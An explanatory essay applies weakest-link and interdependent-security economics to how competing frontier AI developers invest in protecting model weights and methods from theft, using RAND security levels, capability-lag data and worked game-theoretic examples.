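# Weakest-link and interdependent security among competing frontier AI developers

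## What one breach can cost everyone

In weakest-link security, a group is only as well protected as its least protected member. Interdependent security is the broader term for any situation in which one member's risk, and so its reason to spend on protection, depends on what the others spend. Economists developed both ideas to study other problems, such as flood defences and airline baggage, but they also fit the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

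RAND (2024), an American research institute, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. A company that trains them is a frontier developer, or developer for short. Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, judged in the 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main line of competition. If that is right, a thief who breaches any one developer may obtain most of the capabilities that all of them have. Near-frontier capability is what models at most a few months behind the best one can do. A leak occurs when an unauthorised party obtains that capability through a breach of any developer.

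### What a thief gets

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and of the research and data collection behind it. They would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They would also need to know the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but developers find it harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

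The owner also loses control over what the model does. Developers normally let customers use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, where staff and software can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere avoids all these controls. The copy still has the behaviour it was trained to show, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but the thief can train that out. The same is true of models that companies publish for anyone to download. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that further training can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

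A developer cannot revoke a stolen copy of a model the way it can change a stolen password. A thief who wants the model for one attack will also care little if the developer releases a better one six months later.

Capability can also leak through a developer's training methods, even if the weights stay secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that average rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of methods could reach the same result with a third of the computing power. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, which fill terabytes and can be kept on a few locked servers. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, points out that a secret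 method may be a couple of lines of code, and people carry such knowledge with them when they change jobs. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* rated human routes, such as careless talk or a recruited employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Unlike someone who steals weights, someone who steals a method still has to train a model and needs the chips to do it.

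The other route is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The attacker poses as a customer, asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*, a commentary of July 2026, accuses Chinese developers of doing this systematically to American models through proxy accounts. People disagree about how much distillation yields. Brundage thought the effect was sometimes overstated. He had not seen anyone prove that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. That comparison involves one pair of models from early 2025, so it settles little about distillation today. Brundage also saw no easy way to prevent distillation without making the product less useful.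 Securing a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from collecting its answers, which limits what any spending on weight security can achieve.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including distillation, and set out five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

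| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
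| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a fully isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, the lowest levels of the scale, but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

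RAND wrote of its top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so developers would need equipment that did not yet exist, and probably help from the national security community.

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, which now works with security staff from several developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The design puts development on a network with no outside connection and keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. The aim is for developers to be able, by 2028 or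 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. If nobody can secure those links, training one model across several sites may be infeasible.

RAND has since partly revised its verdict. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), SL5 facilities could be built today with proven technology. But they would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not provide SL5 security for a company that trains new models and serves the public from the same infrastructure.

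Few developers seem to have been near that point. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. This was her own estimate, because developers do not publish their levels, and it is now well over a year old. In August 2026 RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* listed 262 controls for reaching SL3, meant to be feasible within six to twelve months, which suggests that some developers had not yet reached it. If a thief needs to breach only one developer, those at the bottom of Thiergart's range matter more than the average.

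The same is true inside a single company. RAND warns that money spent against hackers does not make up for a gap in physical security, and that one forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights undoes the protection of all the others. But a company's managers can find the weak spot and pay to fix it, while competing companies have no shared management and each decides for itself.

### Two ways for two developers to end up unprotected

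Protection against a leak is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a group, including those who paid nothing towards it. If a developer's security keeps near-frontier capability away from a thief, its rivals also keep their advantage over the thief, and outsiders escape whatever the thief would have done. Economists call such effects on others externalities. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, draws the usual conclusion that firms will probably spend too little on preventing a breach because they do not bear all the losses, which include harm to competitors and to national security. Brundage notes that a company may escape even its own share of the losses if the public never learns of the breach.

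In his view, the main drawback of security is lost time. Research slows down when fewer employees are allowed to access the weights and teams cannot see each other's work, and a company whose rivals are a few months behind can lose only a little time before they catch up.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally strong models, and each is deciding whether to adopt a security measure that costs it $6 million a year, after subtracting any savings unrelated to the other company. If both adopt it, the lower risk of a leak is worth $8 million a year to each, for a net gain of $2 million. If neither does, each gets 0. The table, in millions of dollars a year, compares two assumptions about what happens when only one developer adopts the measure. In the first, each measure provides half the benefit, so a single one is worth $4 million to each company. In the second, a single one is worth nothing,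 because the thief takes much the same capability from the other company. A's result comes first in each cell.

| Who invests | Each measure does half the job | Nothing works unless both invest |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A | −2, 4 | −6, 0 |
| Only B | 4, −2 | 0, −6 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A's best response is the choice that leaves A best off, given what B does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no one gains by changing only their own choice.

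Suppose each developer's measure provides half the protection. If B invests, A gets 2 by investing and 4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −2 by investing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is that neither invests, although both would prefer that both invest. This is free-riding, in which a developer gains by leaving the expense to others.

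Now suppose that security investments work only if both developers make them. If B invests, A does best to invest too, since it gains 2 by investing and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, since it would otherwise spend 6 for nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. The developers can get stuck in the second, a coordination failure, even though neither would gain by holding back if the other invested. A may hold back because it doubts that B will invest. If A puts the probability that B will invest at *p*, investing brings A an average of 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 6, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds three quarters. The free-riding case has no such threshold, because investing leaves A worse off by 2 however sure it is that B will invest.

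The two failures call for different remedies. A promise that the other side can check may be enough to fix a coordination failure, because once B believes that A will invest, B wants to invest too. Under free-riding, each side has a reason to break that promise, and only a penalty or reward worth more than 2 changes its choice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them had all started out believing that market forces would not produce adequate safeguards. Either failure would justify that belief, so the precedents do not show which failure AI developers face.

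If all developers slow down together to invest in security, each loses less because none falls behind, but each still has an incentive to shirk. Suppose that 5 of the 6 an investor loses is ground lost to its rival, and that the rival gains the same amount. Where each measure provides half the protection, joint investment now leaves each developer with 7 instead of 2. A developer that shirks while the other invests gets 4 plus the 5 in ground gained, for a total of 9, so it is still better off by 2.

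Trust between developers is not always enough to make them invest, though neither column shows this. If the measure cost 10 instead of 6, each developer would end up with −2 even when both invested, so they would agree to do nothing even if they fully trusted each other. If a leak would also cost the public 20, the two measures together would be worth 36 and cost 20, so society would lose by their agreement. Only someone outside the group could correct this, by paying the developers to invest or requiring them to.

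The table had to assume how much one developer's security spending achieves when the others don't spend, and everything else in it followed from that assumption. For real developers, the actual effect depends on how similar their models are, how the thief chooses a target, and how much harm a second breach adds to the first.

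## Checking whether one breach is enough to expose the frontier

How much one developer's security achieves when the others neglect theirs depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. As Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest dyke. If the lowest dyke is one metre high, a neighbour who builds to three metres gains no protection from the extra two.

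Anarchia follows the weakest-link rule. Under the total-effort rule, the usual assumption in the economics of public goods, protection is the sum of everyone's contributions, as when villagers pile sandbags on one shared wall. Under the best-shot rule, protection equals the largest single contribution. For example, if one developer works out how to build an SL5 facility and publishes the design, the others gain nothing from their own poorer designs. The table applies each rule to three members who contribute 1, 3 and 5.

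| Rule | Group's protection | Whose extra effort raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1 | Only the lowest contributor's |
| Total effort | 9 | Anyone's |
| Best shot | 5 | Only the highest contributor's, unless another overtakes |

We can tell which rule fits a given danger by checking whether a thief would get less if one developer put more effort into security while the others' efforts stayed the same. If five developers each had a different secret and the thief wanted all five, each secret protected would reduce what the thief got, so the total-effort rule would fit. But if all five had the same secret, protecting it at four of them would achieve nothing as long as the thief could steal it from the fifth.

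Brooks thinks Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link rule, because a nervous owner can build a dyke around all of their land, including the side that faces the neighbour. Suppose two owners each have half of a square island. Each half has two side-lengths of coast, and a dyke all the way around it is three side-lengths long. The full ring costs half as much again as a coastal dyke, but it keeps its owner dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then builds along their own coast, the two owners will have built five side-lengths of dyke, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated. Cooperation still saves money, but the lowest dyke no longer determines everyone's protection.

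Developers can do the same for part of what they have to lose. A developer's own defences protect its customers' data and its unpublished plans whether or not a rival is breached, but they can't stop a thief from using a rival's equally good model. The closest thing to an inner dyke would be a lead so large that no rival's model could replace the developer's own. How well the weakest-link rule fits therefore depends on how close the developers' models are in capability, which can be measured.

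### Between the lowest and the sum

Most groups fall somewhere between the rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, models the cases between weakest link and total effort by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest give the intermediate cases.

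Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a single formula for the whole range, building on an extension that Cornes proposed in 1993:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here G is the group's protection, each g is one member's contribution, each β is a weight, and ρ (rho) sets how well one member's effort can replace another's. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. It approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as ρ rises towards plus infinity. Values of ρ below 1 but short of the minimum describe what economists call weaker-link goods, where everyone's effort counts but a low contributor's counts for much more.

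If two developers have efforts of 2 and 8, weights of one half each and ρ = −1, protection is 3.2. An extra unit of effort raises protection by 1.16 if it comes from the less protected developer, but by only 0.07, a sixteenth as much, if it comes from the better protected one. Under the strict weakest-link rule, the second increase would be zero.

### The chance that somebody loses a model

Security comes in probabilities more naturally than in heights, so it helps to restate the problem that way. Let pᵢ be the chance that a thief successfully breaches developer *i* in a given year, and suppose that breaches are independent, so that one developer's luck has no bearing on another's. There is no leak only if every developer holds out. The chance of that is the product of their separate chances of holding out, and the chance of a leak is whatever remains:

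P(leak) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all developers are multiplied together. If five developers each have a 10% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one of them improves to 1%, the chance is still 35%. That developer cuts its own risk by nine tenths and the group's by about a seventh. If all five improve to 1%, the chance drops to 4.9%.

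By the same formula, when one developer lowers its annual breach risk by one percentage point, the chance of a leak falls by ∏(1 − pⱼ) points, multiplied over the *other* developers. This product is the chance that none of the others suffers a breach, which is the only case where the improvement makes a difference to the group. With five developers, the chance of a leak falls by 0.96 points if the other four each have a 1% risk, 0.66 points if they each have a 10% risk, and 0.06 points if they each have a 50% risk. The same improvement therefore reduces the chance of a leak about fifteen times as much when the others are at 1% as when they are at 50%.

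This rule is still much less extreme than Anarchia's weakest-link rule. Suppose one developer has a 50% risk of a breach and the other four have 1% each. Cutting the careless developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the group's risk by 0.96 points, while the same cut for a careful developer lowers it by 0.49 points, about half as much. Under the weakest-link rule, the careful developer's cut would make no difference. When all the risks are small, the formula is close to simple addition, so five risks of 1% give a group risk of 4.9%. In Cornes and Hartley's terms, multiplying the developers' chances of avoiding a breach corresponds to ρ = 0, which is a weaker-link rule but not an extreme one.

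Anarchia's weakest-link rule applies again if breaches are closely correlated. On the island, the same sea presses against every dyke. The equivalent for developers is a single attacker who tries all of them and gets into every one whose defences are below the attacker's ability. RAND's security levels describe defences in this way, since each is defined by the attacker it should stop. Anyone able to breach the best-protected developer could then breach all the others, and the chance of a leak is the highest of the individual risks. If five developers each have a 10% risk, the chance of a leak is 10%, and it stays at 10% after one of them reduces its own risk to 1%.

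Real breaches probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Developers that rely on the same cloud company or software can be breached through the same flaw, but whether an employee at one developer takes a bribe has little bearing on whether staff at another would. For five developers, each with a 10% chance of being breached, the chance of a leak would then be between 10% and 41%. Both calculations assume that the attacker doesn't seek out the weakest defences, and an attacker who does would need a separate model.

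### When the models are not equally good

So far every breach has counted as equally bad. But a thief gains more from the best model than from the fifth best, and gains nothing from a model no better than one anybody can download. One way to measure a theft is therefore by how many months the stolen model is ahead of the best open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). If the thief breaches several developers, only the best of the stolen models counts.

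Suppose three developers lead the best open-weight model by 4, 3 and 1 months, and each has a 10% risk of a breach each year. The leader contributes 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 months, to the expected loss. A breach of the second developer matters only if the leader is not breached, so it adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.27 months. A breach of the third matters only if neither of the others is breached, so it adds 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.08 months. The total is about 0.75 months, which is an average over many years, most of them without a theft.

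If the leader cuts its risk to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.43 months. If the developer in last place does so instead, the loss falls only to 0.68 months. If all three developers are equal, each with a lead of 4 months, the expected loss starts at 1.08 months and falls to 0.79 when one of them cuts its risk to 1%. That is a 27% reduction, compared with 43% for a leader with weaker rivals.

A badly protected developer with a mediocre model may matter less than a decently protected one with the best model. An analyst who follows the strict weakest-link view and looks only for the lowest security level would then pick the wrong developer.

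### How close the leading developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. From February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place, until mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The count goes by model, so it may include changes between two models from the same company.

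In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 a month, so that gap equals about a week of progress. At that rate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) and Meta's Muse Spark (154.6) were about five months behind the leaders. That is a little longer than Brundage's "a few months", although the four models' uncertainty ranges overlap. Google's model was also four months old by then, so its earlier release explains part of its gap.

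By November the order had changed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On a separate index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic had led in September, with OpenAI second and Meta third. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

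Users' votes ranked the developers in yet another order. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives scores for the week of 16 November from Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous answers. Google was first with 1,527 points, while Meta's best model had 1,511 and Anthropic's had 1,506. No OpenAI model was in the top ten.

Epoch's own index had a clearer leader that month, Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Subtracting the midyear scores from that number would be risky, because *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index.

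So no developer seems to keep a large lead for long, and the top three or four swap places. This affects the calculation with leads of 4, 3 and 1 months, where the leader's security mattered most. If the three developers take turns in each position, nobody can predict whose security will matter most. A developer that cuts its risk to 1% then lowers the expected loss by an average of 28%, from 0.75 months to 0.54, almost the same reduction as with three equal models.

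Security also takes longer to build than a lead lasts. RAND allows six to twelve months to reach SL3, and at the recent pace the top position would change hands several times in that period, so securing only the current leader would not work. Over a year or so, the leading developers are close to interchangeable as targets, and to that extent the weakest-link premise holds.

### How far open-weight models trail

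Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, which also comes to about six months at a rate of 15 points a year, so six months is the better figure to compare with leads converted from index scores.

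Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their makers can't see and train for. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and developers of closed models sometimes hold their best ones back. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, finds from private tests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that faults at companies hosting open-weight models may exaggerate the gap on those tests. A thief inside a developer's network might also find an unreleased model, which no public comparison includes.

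The lag also varies with the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because there were fewer tests. The measured lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against extending these results beyond cyber capabilities.

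Later tests of hacking also found open-weight models behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Yet on Arena, Kimi K3 was only 39 points behind the top model in November. On the scale such rankings use, that means users would prefer the top model's answer about 56% of the time. Stealing a leading model would therefore give almost nothing to someone who wants a chatbot, but it might help someone a lot if they want to break into well-defended software.

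A lag between release dates can also hide how far ahead the frontier is on the day of a theft. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this with Artificial Analysis scores. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI's results show the same gap. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in or before February, and in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing.

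The table applies the earlier calculation to Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores. The baseline is GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, with a score of 152.7. Each model's distance from that score is converted into months at 1.25 points a month.

| Model | Index score | Lead over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 6.6 months |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 1.9 months |
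| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 1.5 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | None |

If each of the first four developers has a 10% risk of a breach, an invented figure, the expected loss is 1.5 months. If OpenAI alone cuts its risk to 1%, the expected loss falls to 1.0. If OpenAI and Anthropic both do, it falls to 0.45, but if Google and Meta do so instead, it falls only to 1.3. At that moment, then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's security mattered a great deal, and Google's and Meta's mattered a little. xAI's did not matter by this measure, because a thief could download a better model than xAI's. The scores are too uncertain for the decimals to be reliable, and the November releases would change the order, but the difference between the two pairs is large enough to hold even if the scores are well off.

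The right baseline also depends on the thief, because a government might have access to closed models made by its own companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Including closed models made little difference to China's baseline in mid-2026, as Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored only half a point more than GLM-5.2.

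### Where the weakest-link picture fails

While GPT-4 was far ahead, a thief who wanted the best model had only one place to steal it from. Security at weaker rivals would have made little difference to that risk. The model's safety from theft depended on OpenAI's own spending on security, so the weakest-link rule did not apply. The same would be true of any future developer that pulled well ahead of the rest and stayed there for longer than it takes to build good defences.

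The weakest-link picture also fails if open-weight models come close enough to the frontier. If three developers are only half a month ahead of those models and each has a 10% risk of a breach, the expected loss is about four days of that lead. A breach could still be a disaster for the developer that suffers it, which might lose customer data or an unreleased model. But the developers would have little left to protect in common, and a joint security programme justified by the danger of a leak would be protecting capabilities that anyone could soon download.

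The number of links depends on what the thief wants, because only developers that have that capability count. If only two developers have a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, and each has a 10% annual risk of theft, the chance that at least one model is stolen within a year is 19%. With five such developers, it would be 41%. The number of links rises as rivals catch up, until an open-weight model with the same capability makes theft pointless.

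Suppose one developer has a new capability to itself for two months, three developers have it for the next two, and five have it for two more, after which an open-weight model matches it. That adds up to 18 months of exposure across the developers. If each has a 10% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft over the six months is 15%. If the first developer's annual risk is only 1%, the chance is still 10%, because two thirds of the exposure is at its rivals. If the open-weight model arrives after four months instead of six, the chance of a theft falls from 15% to 7%, but would-be thieves can then download a model with the same capability two months sooner.

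## Working out spending when the least secure developer sets the level

If a thief can get much the same capability from any of several developers, the least secure one sets the level of protection for all of them. Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much each member of such a group will spend. He had in mind programmers and system administrators who jointly keep a computer system running, but the same equations fit companies trying to prevent a leak.

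### How much each developer wants to spend

In Varian's model, member *i* chooses an effort xᵢ, and each unit of effort costs it cᵢ. A rule F turns everyone's efforts into one level of protection, which under the weakest-link rule is the lowest effort. P(F) is the system's reliability, meaning here the probability that no leak occurs. It rises with F, but each further unit of protection adds less than the one before. If there is no leak, member *i* keeps something worth vᵢ to it. Its expected payoff is:

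P(F(x))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

If one developer's effort alone decided F, that developer would add effort until the last unit was worth just what it cost. This happens where vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ, with P′ the rate at which reliability rises with effort. The solution is the developer's preferred effort, x̄ᵢ. It is high for a developer that values protection highly or can buy it cheaply, and zero for one that finds even the first unit too expensive.

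Now add a second developer. If its effort is below x̄₁, developer 1 does best to match it exactly, because stopping lower gives up protection worth more than it costs and going higher doesn't raise the minimum. If the second developer's effort is above x̄₁, developer 1 stops at x̄₁, where it has all the protection it is willing to pay for. Its best response is therefore to match the other up to x̄₁ and no further:

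f₁(x₂) = min(x₂, x̄₁)

In equilibrium, the two developers make the same effort, which can be anywhere from zero up to the lower of x̄₁ and x̄₂. Above that limit, the less willing developer would cut back. Within the range, both developers do better at higher levels of effort, and Varian thought it natural to expect them to settle at the top.

In this example, P = 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718, so each unit of effort removes 63% of the remaining risk. Three developers, A, B and C, all pay 1 per unit of effort, but they put different values on avoiding a leak. With this P, a developer's preferred chance of a leak is its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it puts on avoiding a leak.

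| Developer | Value of avoiding a leak | Preferred effort | Preferred reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.00 | 95% |
| B | 10 | 2.30 | 90% |
| C | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the three developers can end up at any common effort between 0 and 0.69, so they reach at most 50% reliability. A would be willing to pay for 95%, but it can't reach that level by spending more on its own security.

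If one manager ran all three companies, each extra unit of protection would cost 3 (1 at each company), and the value at stake would be 20 + 10 + 2 = 32. The optimal chance of a leak would then be 3/32, or 9.4%, for a reliability of 90.6%. When the developers decide separately, the chance of a leak is at least five times as high.

Effort would not actually fall to zero, the bottom of the range, because every developer will spend something to protect its own data and plans. The top of the range is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the strict minimum rule. If breaches are independent and the developers' chances of avoiding a breach multiply, the remaining risk at A and B makes C's effort less worthwhile. C then cuts back, which makes A's and B's efforts less worthwhile too. With these three values, the only equilibrium is then for nobody to spend anything on the common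 protection.

The same three companies behave quite differently under the total-effort rule. A wants a total effort of 3.00. Once A supplies it, B and C already have more protection than either would pay for, so they contribute nothing. In this equilibrium, the only one, A pays the full 3.00 and reliability is 95%. Reliability at the joint optimum is 96.9%, so free-riding by B and C lowers it fairly little.

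Total effort has its own defect, because the company with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. If B's cost per unit fell to 0.6, its ratio would be about 17, still below A's 20, so A would pay for everything at a cost of 1 per unit.

The member most willing to spend sets the level under total effort, and the least willing member sets it under weakest link. This is why Varian found that, when members' costs differ, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. Suppose every developer values avoiding a leak at 10, and each one's cost per unit of effort is a random number between 1 and 9. Adding developers makes it more likely that one has a very low cost and another a very high one. The table shows the average reliability in the best equilibrium.

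| Number of developers | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% |

The joint optimum under the weakest-link rule depends on the members' average cost, so it stays at 50% on average however many developers there are. The shortfall, however, grows with more developers.

The effect of adding a developer depends on its value, though. If a fourth developer with a value of 20 joins A, B and C, the best equilibrium stays at 50%. If the newcomer's value is only 1.25, the best equilibrium drops to 20%. If C's model instead falls so far behind that no thief wants it, C stops being a link, and the best equilibrium for A and B rises to 90% even though C's security hasn't improved.

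### Paying the least willing developer

A and B can do better than accept C's 50% by paying C to do more. The next table gives everyone's expected payoff when all three developers are at the same level. The last column is for outsiders, such as the public and other companies, whose stake in avoiding a leak is 100.

| Reliability | A | B | C | All three developers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
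| 50% | 9.31 | 4.31 | 0.31 | 13.92 | 50 |
| 90% | 15.70 | 6.70 | −0.50 | 21.89 | 90 |
| 90.6% | 15.76 | 6.70 | −0.55 | 21.90 | 90.6 |
| 97.7% | 15.76 | 5.99 | −1.83 | 19.92 | 97.7 |

Going from 50% to 90% costs each developer an extra 1.61. After paying this, A gains 6.39 and B gains 2.39, while C loses 0.81. If A and B together pay C a little more than 0.81, all three are better off. Stopping at 90% gives them nearly all the gains from cooperation, since going to the joint optimum of 90.6% would add less than 0.01 to their combined payoff.

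Paying C creates two practical problems. A and B could each afford to pay C alone, so each would like the other to do it, and the weakest-link problem among three companies becomes a free-rider problem between two. B might also notice that C gets paid for being reluctant, and start claiming that it, too, finds security hardly worth the money.

The form of the payment also matters. If A and B simply give C 0.81 at the start, C does best by keeping the money and leaving its effort at 0.69. They could instead pay once C proves it has reached 90% reliability, or cover part of every unit C spends. If they covered 80%, C's own cost would fall to 0.2 per unit and its preferred reliability would rise to 90%, so it would have no reason to stop short of that level. This would cost A and B 1.84, more than the minimum payment of 0.81, but they would still gain 6.94 between them.

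Since C is also a competitor, A and B may not want to send it money that frees up its budget for training models. Help in kind avoids some of this problem. If A shares tools or a tested design that cut C's cost per unit to 0.2, C will choose 90% on its own. Sharing work it has already done may also be cheaper for A than covering C's bills.

The, calculations so far leave out outsiders, who have a stake of 100. Including them raises the total value at risk to 132, which makes the optimal chance of a leak 3/132 and the optimal security level 97.7%. Even A, which wants the most security of the three developers, would choose only 95% if the decision were its own. At 97.7%, the developers' combined payoff is 1.98 lower than at their own optimum, while outsiders gain 7.10. A government could pay the developers for this loss and the public would still be well ahead.

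### When identical developers get it right

Varian's most reassuring result is that when all members of a group have the same values and costs, the best equilibrium is the level a single manager would choose. Suppose there are three developers like A. Each prefers 95%, so the best equilibrium is 95%. A single manager would also choose 95%, because adding identical developers multiplies the total cost and total value equally.

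Under a strict weakest-link rule, identical developers spend the right amount on security even though they ignore the harm a breach does to their rivals. This conflicts with the usual argument that ignoring such harm leads companies to underspend. Each unit of effort at one company is useless without a matching unit at the others, so a developer that pays only its own share and counts only its own benefit has the same ratio of benefit to cost as the group.

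The result also requires that the developers reach the best equilibrium, rather than one of the many worse ones, and that a leak harms nobody outside the group. The second condition plainly fails for frontier AI. With three developers like A and an outside stake of 100, the optimum is 98.1% instead of 95%. If the outside stake is 1,000, the optimum is 99.7%, and the developers' preferred chance of a leak is about eighteen times too high.

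Varian also asked whether the law could make up for differences between members. Under strict liability, the liable party compensates the other for a failure, regardless of how careful either was. A party that expects full compensation therefore has no reason to make any effort. This can be harmless under total effort, because the liable party does all the work anyway, but under the weakest-link rule one party's lack of effort leaves everyone with no security.

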